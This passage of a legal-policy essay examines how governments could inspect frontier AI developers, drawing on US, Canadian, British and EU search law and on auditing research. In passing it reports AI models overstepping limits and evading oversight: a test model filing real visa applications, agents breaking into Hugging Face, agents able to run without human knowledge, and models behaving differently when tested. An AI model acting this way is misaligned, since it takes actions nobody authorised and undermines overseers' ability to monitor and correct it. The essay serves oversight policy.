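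Congress could openly pressure developers to consent by requiring a licence to release a frontier model and making inspection a condition of it. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of such conditions. In *See*, which required warrants for business inspections, the Court said it was not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a company opens for business or markets a product. In *Cedar Point*, it said the government should have little trouble justifying reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit.

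But a state cannot attach whatever conditions it likes to a licence. In *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926), California would let a private trucking firm use the public highways only if it accepted the legal duties of a carrier serving the general public. The Court struck down this requirement. It reasoned that California could deny some privileges altogether, but if it could grant them in exchange for giving up constitutional rights, those rights could be "manipulated out of existence".

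In *Wyman v. James* (1971), by contrast, the Supreme Court let New York stop welfare payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit. The Court doubted that the visit was a search, and thought it reasonable in any case because it was limited and the caseworker gave notice.

Property law has a more exact test. When a shop owner in Oregon asked to expand her store, the city demanded some of her land for flood control and a public path. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court required such a demand to be related and roughly proportional to the project's effects. *Dolan* was about taking land, but the Court used the same test when it discussed inspections in *Cedar Point*.

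Requiring a developer to let officials test whether a new model can help someone build a weapon would probably pass, because the test is closely related to the danger of releasing that model. A requirement to open every internal message and customer log for as long as the company exists would be much harder to defend.

None of this helps the administration's current scheme, because no statute has created a licence for developers to accept. The government can't rely on both consent and licensing to justify access. If access is voluntary, companies must be free to refuse it, and if officials make it a condition of releasing a model, they are running a licensing system that their own order disclaims.

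### When does a private search count as the government's?

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company's representatives broke into the safes and desk of an executive it had dismissed, and some of his papers ended up with the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let prosecutors keep them because no official had taken part in the break-in.

The Fourth Amendment can still apply to a private company's search when the government encourages it. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules on testing train crews for alcohol and drugs. Railroads had to test after serious accidents and could choose to test after some other incidents. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and union contracts, made clear that it wanted the tests, and given itself a right to the results.

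The government still won the case because the Court found the tests reasonable even without a warrant. So if a private auditor counts as an agent of the government, the audit must satisfy the Fourth Amendment, but it is not unlawful for that reason alone.

A duty to report raises a weaker objection than a duty to search. Federal law makes internet companies report child sexual abuse images that they find, but does not make them look. Largely for that reason, appeals courts have generally treated the companies' own scanning as a private search. But in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that the nonprofit that receives the reports was a government body or at least an agent of one, because Congress had given it special duties and powers. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion.

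### Would the FRONTIER Act's verifiers be government agents?

The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to assess the largest developers and to refer an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours. A developer that kept its verifier out would face daily fines.

The licensing rules give the government considerable control over how verifiers work. Under the text before the U.S. Congress, an applicant must submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. A verifier can lose its licence if it strays from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. It can also lose it if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers therefore have a strong incentive to inspect thoroughly, using methods the government has approved.

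On the other side, the developer picks the verifier, and no official directs the verifier's daily work. The Supreme Court held in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974) that heavy regulation does not by itself make a private company's actions those of the state. That case involved a regulated utility that had cut off a customer's electricity. Public companies already have to hire private accountants, who must report certain illegal acts to the securities regulator if the company fails to do so. Courts have not usually treated those audits as government searches.

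The accountants are a good comparison for the yearly compliance audits in Illinois and for smaller developers under the FRONTIER Act. The licensed verifiers are closer to the railroads in *Skinner*, which were also private and had more choice about the optional tests than a verifier would have about its assessments. A court would probably find that the verifiers were acting for the government.

Developers could then argue that the assessments were unreasonable. The verifier's limited purpose and the developer's right to set security rules would support the government's case, but the lack of any neutral review before fines begin would weaken it, for the reason the Court gave in *Patel*.

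Whether the verifier was a private party or the government's agent would also matter when officials asked for its files. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), where FedEx employees had found powder in a damaged parcel, an official may look again at what a private searcher has already seen, but may not go further. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees of a private company had opened a misdelivered shipment of films and read the labels, but FBI agents still needed a warrant to watch the films. If a private verifier had copied a month of logs and read only a sample, an official who opened the rest would be conducting a new search. If the verifier was the government's agent, the private-search rule would not cover even the sample.

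### Evaluators on call

Leicht prefers private evaluators partly because placing officials inside companies would be too intrusive. Leicht expects that a company chat channel would go quiet if the National Security Agency joined it. Private evaluators would put a layer between the government and the people with deep access, and they have expertise that agencies lack.

But in Leicht's plan the White House could ask the evaluators to investigate an incident or check whether a company was following the secret framework, and the evaluators could call an official who had the power to step in. An evaluator acting at the government's request looks much less private than one who chooses her own questions. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), Judge McMahon found that the government had effectively outsourced an investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank and its lawyers, so a trader's answers to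 those lawyers counted as compelled by the government. The case concerned self-incrimination, but a developer could apply the same reasoning to an evaluator sent by the White House.

### Deputies and informers

Otis complained that writs gave power to deputies and servants whom no judge had approved. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, because a verifier applying for a licence must name the subcontractors it proposes to use and describe the assessors' technical qualifications. This tells the government, though not a judge, who is getting in.

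The auditors' incentives also differ from those of customs officers. A customs officer received a third of the value of condemned goods, so he gained by searching widely. A verifier depends on the developer for its next contract and may gain by overlooking problems. Karpf compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also expects many of the evaluators to take better-paid jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. Under the bill, the threat of losing a licence is meant to counter these incentives, but Anthropic's voluntary arrangement has no similar penalty.

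Informing would be easier than it was in Boston. An employee worried about a model could tell an on-site auditor, without approaching an official or swearing an oath. That might partly solve Hutchinson's problem with frightened witnesses. It also means that an unsworn remark could reach the government within three days if it convinced a verifier that danger was imminent. Under the Act of 1660, a householder could at least sue an informer whose story was false.

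## Is standing access necessary?

In 1761 Jeremiah Gridley argued that the Crown needed general writs to collect its revenue. Under the second condition of the *Burger* test, a government that inspected AI developers without warrants would also have to argue that its inspections were necessary. It could cite nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses, where federal inspectors already work on site, and recent research on how much auditors can learn about AI systems from different kinds of access.

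### Three industries with resident inspectors

| | Nuclear power plants | National banks | Slaughterhouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule | National Bank Act | Federal Meat Inspection Act |
| Who is on site | Resident inspectors | Resident teams at the largest banks; others get a full examination every 12 to 18 months | Inspectors whenever the plant is slaughtering |
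| What they can examine | Work in progress across the site | All the bank's affairs, with power to question officers under oath | Every animal before slaughter and every carcass afterwards |
| Main limits on inspectors | The plant's security and radiation rules; postings have usually ended after seven years | Revealing borrowers' names without permission is a crime; senior examiners must wait a year before working for the bank | Accepting any gift from the business is a felony |

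The nuclear rule is the closest to the access Anthropic has given METR. A plant must give its resident inspector "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. Employees may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The owner must also provide an office, with a suggested size of 250 square feet, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule.

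The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the access rule in August 1979, less than five months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In an explanation quoted in an internal NRC memo from 1980, it said inspectors needed immediate access "to conduct unfettered reviews of work in progress". The company that ran the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote to the commission after an inspector questioned its entry procedures. The NRC's position was that inspectors must get "immediate unescorted access" except in certain areas.

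In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the commission to justify a wholesale revision of its rules, and noted that the commission had already "rebaselined" its oversight of reactors.

Inspectors are always present in slaughterhouses because they must inspect every carcass. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture could not leave this task to company employees while its own inspectors watched. Plants that only process meat usually get one visit per shift. An AI law that required officials to approve every model before release would create a similar task, but a general duty to look out for danger would not.

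### Do resident inspectors catch more?

Nobody has randomly assigned resident inspectors to some nuclear plants and not others, so the evidence on what they add is indirect. Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) analysed more than 1,000 inspections and found that inspectors often missed violations, and that some were much better than others at detecting them.

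Inspectors can also miss a danger when they are on site. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, discovered that acid had corroded a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have caught the problem. The commission's staff knew of warning signs, such as rust clogging the air filters, but had not realised what they meant.

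The evidence from banking is better. In 1983, the federal agency that supervised savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the examiners did not go. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared the institutions this office supervised with those elsewhere. With fewer examinations, the institutions under this office took much bigger risks and failed more often. This is good evidence that examinations work, but the examiners had been visiting periodically rather than working on site permanently.

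Finding a problem also does little good if nobody acts on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

Meat inspection shows that the constant presence of inspectors does not protect against a hazard they cannot detect. In 1993 an outbreak of *E. coli* from Jack in the Box hamburgers killed four children, although the meat had passed federal inspection. Inspectors checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which cannot reveal bacteria. The Department of Agriculture responded by requiring laboratory tests and written safety plans.

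The department also ran a pilot at 30 plants with fewer inspectors on the slaughter line, and judged that the chicken plants did no worse than others. The GAO reviewed the pilot in 2013 and was not satisfied with the data behind this conclusion, so it is still unclear how much the extra inspectors add.

### Does surprise help?

Lars Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones (*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, 2017). They expected the unannounced inspections to reveal more violations, but found no significant difference. This result may not carry over to everything an AI inspector would check, because a developer can change a monitoring setting in minutes, whereas a hospital probably cannot change much in the weeks before a visit.

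Occasional visits can change how a business behaves, even without a resident inspector. California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar businesses the agency had not inspected. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they found 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected businesses.

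A study from India is harder to reconcile with limiting inspectors' discretion. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat to increase inspections at a random half of 960 factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had a good idea which factories polluted most. The neutral inspection plans that American courts prefer may therefore catch less. A regulator could recover some of the difference by going to a judge with its reasons for suspecting a particular company.

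### When inspectors get too close

Familiarity can make inspectors less strict. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The factories may have improved between visits, although the researchers tried to account for this.

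After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff described colleagues who deferred to the banks they examined. One told Beim that they "saw the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid their own private pollution auditors. In another experiment there, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But it suggests that Illinois and the drafters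 of the FRONTIER Act should worry about letting developers choose their own auditors.

### What can auditors learn about an AI model?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a model, because the answers are certain to come from the system itself. But queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

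Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, how much of the model it could see and how many queries it could make. Two of the tasks are especially relevant to safety, and the team scored both on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the first, a dishonest company answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. It did better when it could see the raw score behind the answer, and better still when it could also see the model's inner layers, because all of these together are harder to fake consistently. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the result demonstrates the problem but does not measure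 any real system.

The second task was to tell whether a large language model was lying. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal workings, the auditor scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and access to one inner layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. An inspector might therefore need access to only a small part of a model's internal workings, and could make up for some missing access with more data.

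However, even with full access, the auditor's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not trained on. For some of these lies, seeing more of the model made the results worse. An official who demanded full access would therefore not necessarily detect more deception.

These experiments did not vary how long the auditor stayed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* does consider time. It proposes four levels of assurance, based on how confident outsiders can be in an audit. The first is the best of current practice, and still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon be audited at the second level, which requires more internal information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

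The paper warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. It recommends automated monitoring for things that change quickly, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture. Only the monitoring would have to run all the time.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

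METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working inside the company and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself.

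*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training data on computing power, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests.

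Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

It would have been hard to work this out from public information. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could have attributed the change to a single jump, an explanation that the scores of unreleased models made untenable. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while Anthropic acknowledged in the private version that it could plausibly be more. METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and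 Huamani, 2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic drew on much less. In May, METR (2026) found that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff used the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. An evaluator can find flaws in an argument this way, but METR needed the company's data to make its own estimate.

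The public got the estimate, but Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence for it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Government inspectors with the same access could read the evidence themselves, but the public would still have to trust the inspectors.

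METR's work is strong evidence that outsiders need access to a company's internal workings, but weaker evidence that they need standing access. The assessment took eleven weeks and addressed two questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier temporary pilot at four companies, which concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge.

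The best argument for letting inspectors stay longer is that AI development can move too fast for yearly visits. A developer may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it, and if that model helps to build the next one, inspectors could miss a whole generation. But regular visits, with extra ones when a company starts using a new model internally, would solve most of this problem.

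### What would the alternatives miss?

Incident reports cover only problems that someone has noticed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model under test failed to load a practice government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic reported this itself but did not disclose it publicly until October.

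*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar cases at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

Companies also have a reason not to investigate too thoroughly. Michael Celone and colleagues argue, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), that a careful investigation gives plaintiffs evidence of the company's fault, so firms write down less than they should. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also proposes requiring companies to report near misses and problems during training or internal use, and having independent investigators examine the serious ones.

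Better reports would still depend on evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois do not specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident or what investigation should follow. A duty to preserve logs would help, but only with what the system had recorded, and storing logs does not alert anyone to a problem.

Employees can warn people if the law protects them and someone listens. In 2010, federal bank examiners learned that Wells Fargo had received about 700 internal complaints about its sales practices. The bank also had resident examiners, but regulators did not fine it for opening accounts without customers' permission until 2016. Whistleblowers cannot report a flaw that no employee has spotted, such as the monitoring weakness METR's tester found at Anthropic.

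Audits with advance notice work well for things a company cannot change quickly, such as its chips, staffing and decision-making, but they would miss records that someone deleted beforehand. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, so an auditor would want to compare test results with logs of ordinary use.

An administrative warrant would still allow surprise visits, but inspectors would have to know what to ask for, and they could learn what happened between visits only from the records. If someone had already copied the model's weights, a warrant would also come too late to prevent the theft.

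Ordinary security rules might prevent some of these incidents. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent testing failures on badly built test environments and thinks years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. If so, an annual audit against those standards could do more good than an inspector stationed at the developer.

Together, these measures would cover most of what a resident inspector might find. They would be weakest on gradual changes like the one METR measured, which broke no rule, hurt nobody and gave employees no obvious wrong to report. The law could require developers to send the regulator the same figures every month, and let inspectors visit to check them.

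### The security cost of more access

A thief could bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who has access to a model's weights. A regulator that kept its own copies of several companies' weights would be a more valuable target for a foreign intelligence service than any one developer.

Most inspections would not need the weights. METR reached its conclusions about Anthropic from records and interviews. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, most of the benefit of internal access came from readings of one inner layer. A developer could produce these readings on its own computers. They are sensitive too, but a thief could not use them to run the model.

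Some investigations would need more than queries. If someone had planted a hidden flaw in a model, queries might never trigger it, and inspectors might have to study the weights directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspectors likewise have to follow the plant's security rules despite their "unfettered" access. A developer could use such rules to obstruct an inspection, so someone else would have to settle disputes over them.

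## How do Canada, Britain and the European Union limit inspection?

Canada kept writs of assistance until 1985, more than two centuries after James Otis attacked them in Boston. Most searches for evidence of crime there now require a judge's permission, but many inspections of businesses do not. Britain still has customs writs, but they are much narrower. The European Union has gone furthest with AI. Since August 2026, its officials have had the power to demand a developer's source code and model weights without asking a judge first.

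### Canada's writs

Four Canadian laws still provided for writs of assistance in 1983, according to the Law Reform Commission of Canada's *Writs of Assistance and Telewarrants* (1983). The writs in the Customs Act and the Excise Act dated from colonial times. Parliament added writs for narcotics in 1929 and for other controlled drugs in 1961. Customs officers and members of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, held the writs, generally for their whole careers.

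In some ways these writs were stronger than Paxton's. Officers could enter by night as well as by day, and they no longer had to meet resistance before using force. The drug writs required a reasonable belief that drugs were on the premises, but the excise writ required no grounds, and its holder could pass it to another officer. One judge complained in 1929 that officials were treating it as "a mere piece of general office equipment".

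Parliament extended the writs to drugs with little thought. In 1929 members debated a different part of the bill, which let courts have drug offenders whipped. In 1961 one member was surprised to learn that police would not need a new writ for each search. The health minister assured the House that there would "certainly be no abuse of this authority". The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Writs Of Assistance* called the spread from customs to drugs a possible example of "the extension of a bad precedent".

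Each writ had to come from a federal judge, who had no power to refuse it. In 1965 the president of the Exchequer Court, Wilbur Jackett, reluctantly concluded that he had to grant any application that was in order. Ten years later another judge, Collier, said he was "shocked and incredulous" at having to give an unknown officer such power on so little information. Both judges still issued the writs, as De Grey had said colonial judges must.

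The Law Reform Commission gave no figure for how often officers used the writs. One RCMP officer who used his powers to help local police called himself a "walking search warrant". RCMP rules required an internal report after each search, but the Department of National Health and Welfare doubted in its *Cannabis Control Policy* (1979) that this review was thorough. The department knew the system well, since its minister had applied for the drug writs until 1978.

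### Did the police need them?

In February 1977, after Collier objected again, the justice minister stopped applying for new writs, but existing holders kept theirs. The following year the government decided that customs and excise officers did not need writs but drug officers did, because traffickers could move or destroy drugs before the police found a judge.

The Law Reform Commission tested this claim against seven cases that the RCMP had offered as proof. It found that in six of them the police could have entered to make an arrest and then searched the people and the area around them. In the seventh, in Edmonton, officers entered a suspected trafficker's hotel room while he was out, to see whether his suitcases contained heroin. They had nearly two hours to get a warrant, but the Commission doubted that a judge could have granted one, because the police only suspected that the drugs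 were there. The writ was therefore most useful for a search that the police probably had no lawful grounds to make.

Later law has undercut the Commission's answer for the other six cases. In *R. v. Feeney* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police generally need a warrant to enter a home even to make an arrest. Canadian law still lets officers search for drugs without a warrant when urgent circumstances make it impracticable to get one. The police were right that some searches cannot wait, but that justified an exception for emergencies rather than a search power that lasted an officer's whole career.

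The Commission recommended abolishing the writs immediately and letting police apply for warrants by telephone. It thought the writs were unnecessary, contrary to common-law tradition and unconstitutional. It did not claim to have found widespread abuse, and said its conclusion did not depend on any.

### Hunter v. Southam and the end of the writs

The constitutional argument was new. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, in force since April 1982, gives everyone a right "to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure". Unlike the Fourth Amendment, the clause does not mention warrants.

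The Supreme Court of Canada first interpreted this right in *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), a case about the search of a business. Competition officials had authorization to search the offices of the *Edmonton Journal* "and elsewhere in Canada". They wanted to examine every file outside the newsroom and refused to name the complainant to the newspaper's lawyers. A member of the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission had approved the search, but the commission also helped to run investigations.

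The Court ruled the search power unconstitutional. Justice Brian Dickson wrote that, where feasible, officials must get permission before a search from someone neutral who can act judicially. They must also show on oath reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence and that they will find evidence of it at the place to be searched. Courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable unless the government proves otherwise.

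The writs did not meet this test. Later that year, in *R. v. Noble*, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that searching a home under a writ violated the Charter. According to the Canadian Senate Special Committee on Illegal Drugs' *Police Practices*, Parliament repealed the writs in 1985. It also introduced telephone warrants, which *Bill C-19* (1984), an article in the *Ottawa Law Review*, traced to the Law Reform Commission's proposals.

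These rulings helped people less if the police had already searched their homes. In *Danielson v. Sterba* (1984), the Federal Court held that it could not quash the grant of a drug writ through certiorari, the usual order for overturning an official decision. In *R. v. Hamill* (1987), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use as evidence drugs that police had found with a writ, because the officers had relied on the law in good faith.

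### Why Canadian inspectors can still visit without a warrant

The Law Reform Commission had deliberately left regulatory inspection for later. The Supreme Court considered it in *Comité paritaire de l'industrie de la chemise v. Potash* (1994). A Quebec law let inspectors from a joint committee of employers and unions enter clothing businesses at any reasonable time, examine wage records and question staff. The inspectors had no warrant, and the committee prosecuted a shirt maker, Jonathan Potash, and his company for obstructing them.

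The Court upheld the inspection power. Justice Gérard La Forest reasoned that an employer in a regulated trade can expect little privacy in records the law requires him to keep. Inspectors often cannot know that a business is underpaying its workers until they inspect it, and those workers may be afraid to complain. If inspectors had to meet the *Hunter* standard, they could visit only businesses they already had good reason to suspect.

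This is more generous to inspectors than American law, which under *Barlow's* requires at least an administrative warrant for ordinary workplaces.

Canada more strictly limits the use of inspection powers to investigate crimes. In *R. v. Jarvis* (2002), the Supreme Court held that tax officials may use their audit powers to check compliance, but must stop using them once their main purpose is to establish criminal liability. From then on they need a warrant, like the police. The same rule would suit AI well, because it would let officials inspect a developer's safety tests but not use inspection powers to build a prosecution. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order companies to hand over records, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

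### Britain's customs writs

The British customs service restricted the use of writs of assistance before Parliament did. According to the Law Reform Commission, by 1817 the service's internal rules required officers to swear to specific information before a magistrate each time they used a writ.

The modern power is in section 161 of the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979. An officer with a writ can enter a building by force and search for goods liable to forfeiture. He must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods are there, and that someone will probably move or destroy them before he can get a search warrant. If he enters at night, he must bring a constable.

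A writ still expires six months after the monarch's death, so those issued in the name of Elizabeth II, who died in September 2022, lapsed in March 2023.

The British writ is still called a writ of assistance and still remains valid for a long time, but it has lost most of the features Otis objected to. It still does not name a place, and the officer still decides for himself whether his suspicion is justified. However, he can use it only when there is no time to ask a judge, and a court can later decide whether there was time. Parliament could give AI inspectors a similar emergency power, for example to stop someone from deleting logs, while requiring warrants for routine visits.

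### Can any British body inspect an AI developer?

The AI Security Institute, the British government's centre for testing advanced models, is the obvious body to inspect AI developers. But the government created it in 2023 without statutory powers, so it tests models only when developers agree.

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, Britain's data protection regulator can issue an "assessment notice" to any developer that handles personal information in Britain. The notice can require the company to admit the regulator's staff to named premises, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it processes data. The company can appeal to a tribunal, and normally does not have to comply until the tribunal has decided. If it refuses without a good reason, the regulator can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or ask a judge for a warrant.

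Parliament strengthened these powers after an embarrassing delay. In March 2018 the regulator announced that it would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing Facebook users' data. The High Court granted the warrant four days later, which left the company time to prepare. The 2018 Act lets the regulator demand immediate access in urgent cases if it reasonably suspects a serious breach.

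Ofcom, the communications regulator, can also inspect companies under the Online Safety Act 2023, but that law covers only some chatbots. These regulators could examine customer conversations or harmful content, but neither has a general right to find out whether a new model could escape its developer's control.

### What the EU can demand from AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives that job to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes Article 91, on requests for information, as the foundation of the enforcement system. The AI Office can ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance.

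The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials evaluate the model itself to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the developer's documents have not settled the question. Officials can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but it does not need a warning or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

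Officials can demand access through an API, the connection that lets one program query another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The evaluation power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the AI Act that summer, but not Article 92. The detailed rules followed on August 10, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

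Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go well beyond queries. Officials may ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- access to the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and potentially more

This resembles what Anthropic gave METR, except that the developer cannot withdraw it. The European Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the past year, and the company can object to an expert who is not independent.

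A decision requiring access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the time allowed, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. Neither article gives officials a right to enter an office or data centre.

One of the two more worrying rules lets the European Commission decide how a developer must send "real or near real-time information" and for how long. The rule covers transmission, so officials would still need another power to demand a live feed. But it suggests that they expect to use such a power, and it sets no limit on how long a feed could last.

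The other lets officials make a developer switch off any logging that would record what they do with its model. This is reasonable because a company that could see the test questions might train its model to pass. But the company may then have no record of its own if it later wants to prove that officials went too far. Thacher made a similar complaint about writs that required no return.

In urgent cases, the European Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage.

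### How European courts judge inspections

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, extended the right to respect for private life and the home to business premises in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992). The police had searched a lawyer's office to identify the author of an insulting letter to a judge. They had a court's warrant, which let them look for any document that might reveal the author. The Strasbourg court still found the search disproportionate because the warrant was too broad, especially given that the files contained clients' secrets. It added that governments might have more freedom to search businesses than homes.

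Ten years later, in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court extended this protection to companies. French officials investigating price-fixing in roadbuilding had raided 56 companies on one day in 1985 and taken thousands of documents. No judge had approved the raids, and the law let the officials alone decide how many inspections to carry out, how long they lasted and how far they went. The court's ruling that this violated the companies' rights is the closest European equivalent to the one Otis wanted.

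*Colas Est* did not make a warrant compulsory. In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that European Commission officials who inspected the German railway company had not needed a judge's permission, because the EU courts could review the whole inspection afterwards, including the facts. The officials also had to tell the company in writing what they suspected and what they were looking for.

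Deutsche Bahn still won most of its case. Before the first inspection, the European Commission had told its staff about a separate complaint against one of the company's subsidiaries, although the inspection decision did not cover that complaint. The staff came across documents about it, which the Commission used to order two more inspections. The court annulled the decisions ordering those inspections. Officials may follow up evidence they find by chance, but they cannot use one inspection to look for evidence on another subject.

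In *Les Mousquetaires v. Commission* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision under which the European Commission had raided a French supermarket group. The Commission had interviewed the group's suppliers beforehand but had not properly recorded the interviews, so the court could not rely on them as evidence that the Commission's suspicion was justified.

Under these cases, officials need a law that authorizes the inspection and must give specific reasons for it. They must go no further than their purpose requires, and a court must be able to review the inspection later. The AI Act meets the first two requirements on paper. Whether an inspection is proportionate to its purpose will depend on each decision. A demand for a model's weights would be easier to defend if the evaluators suspected a hidden flaw than if they wanted to test how the model answers questions about weapons.

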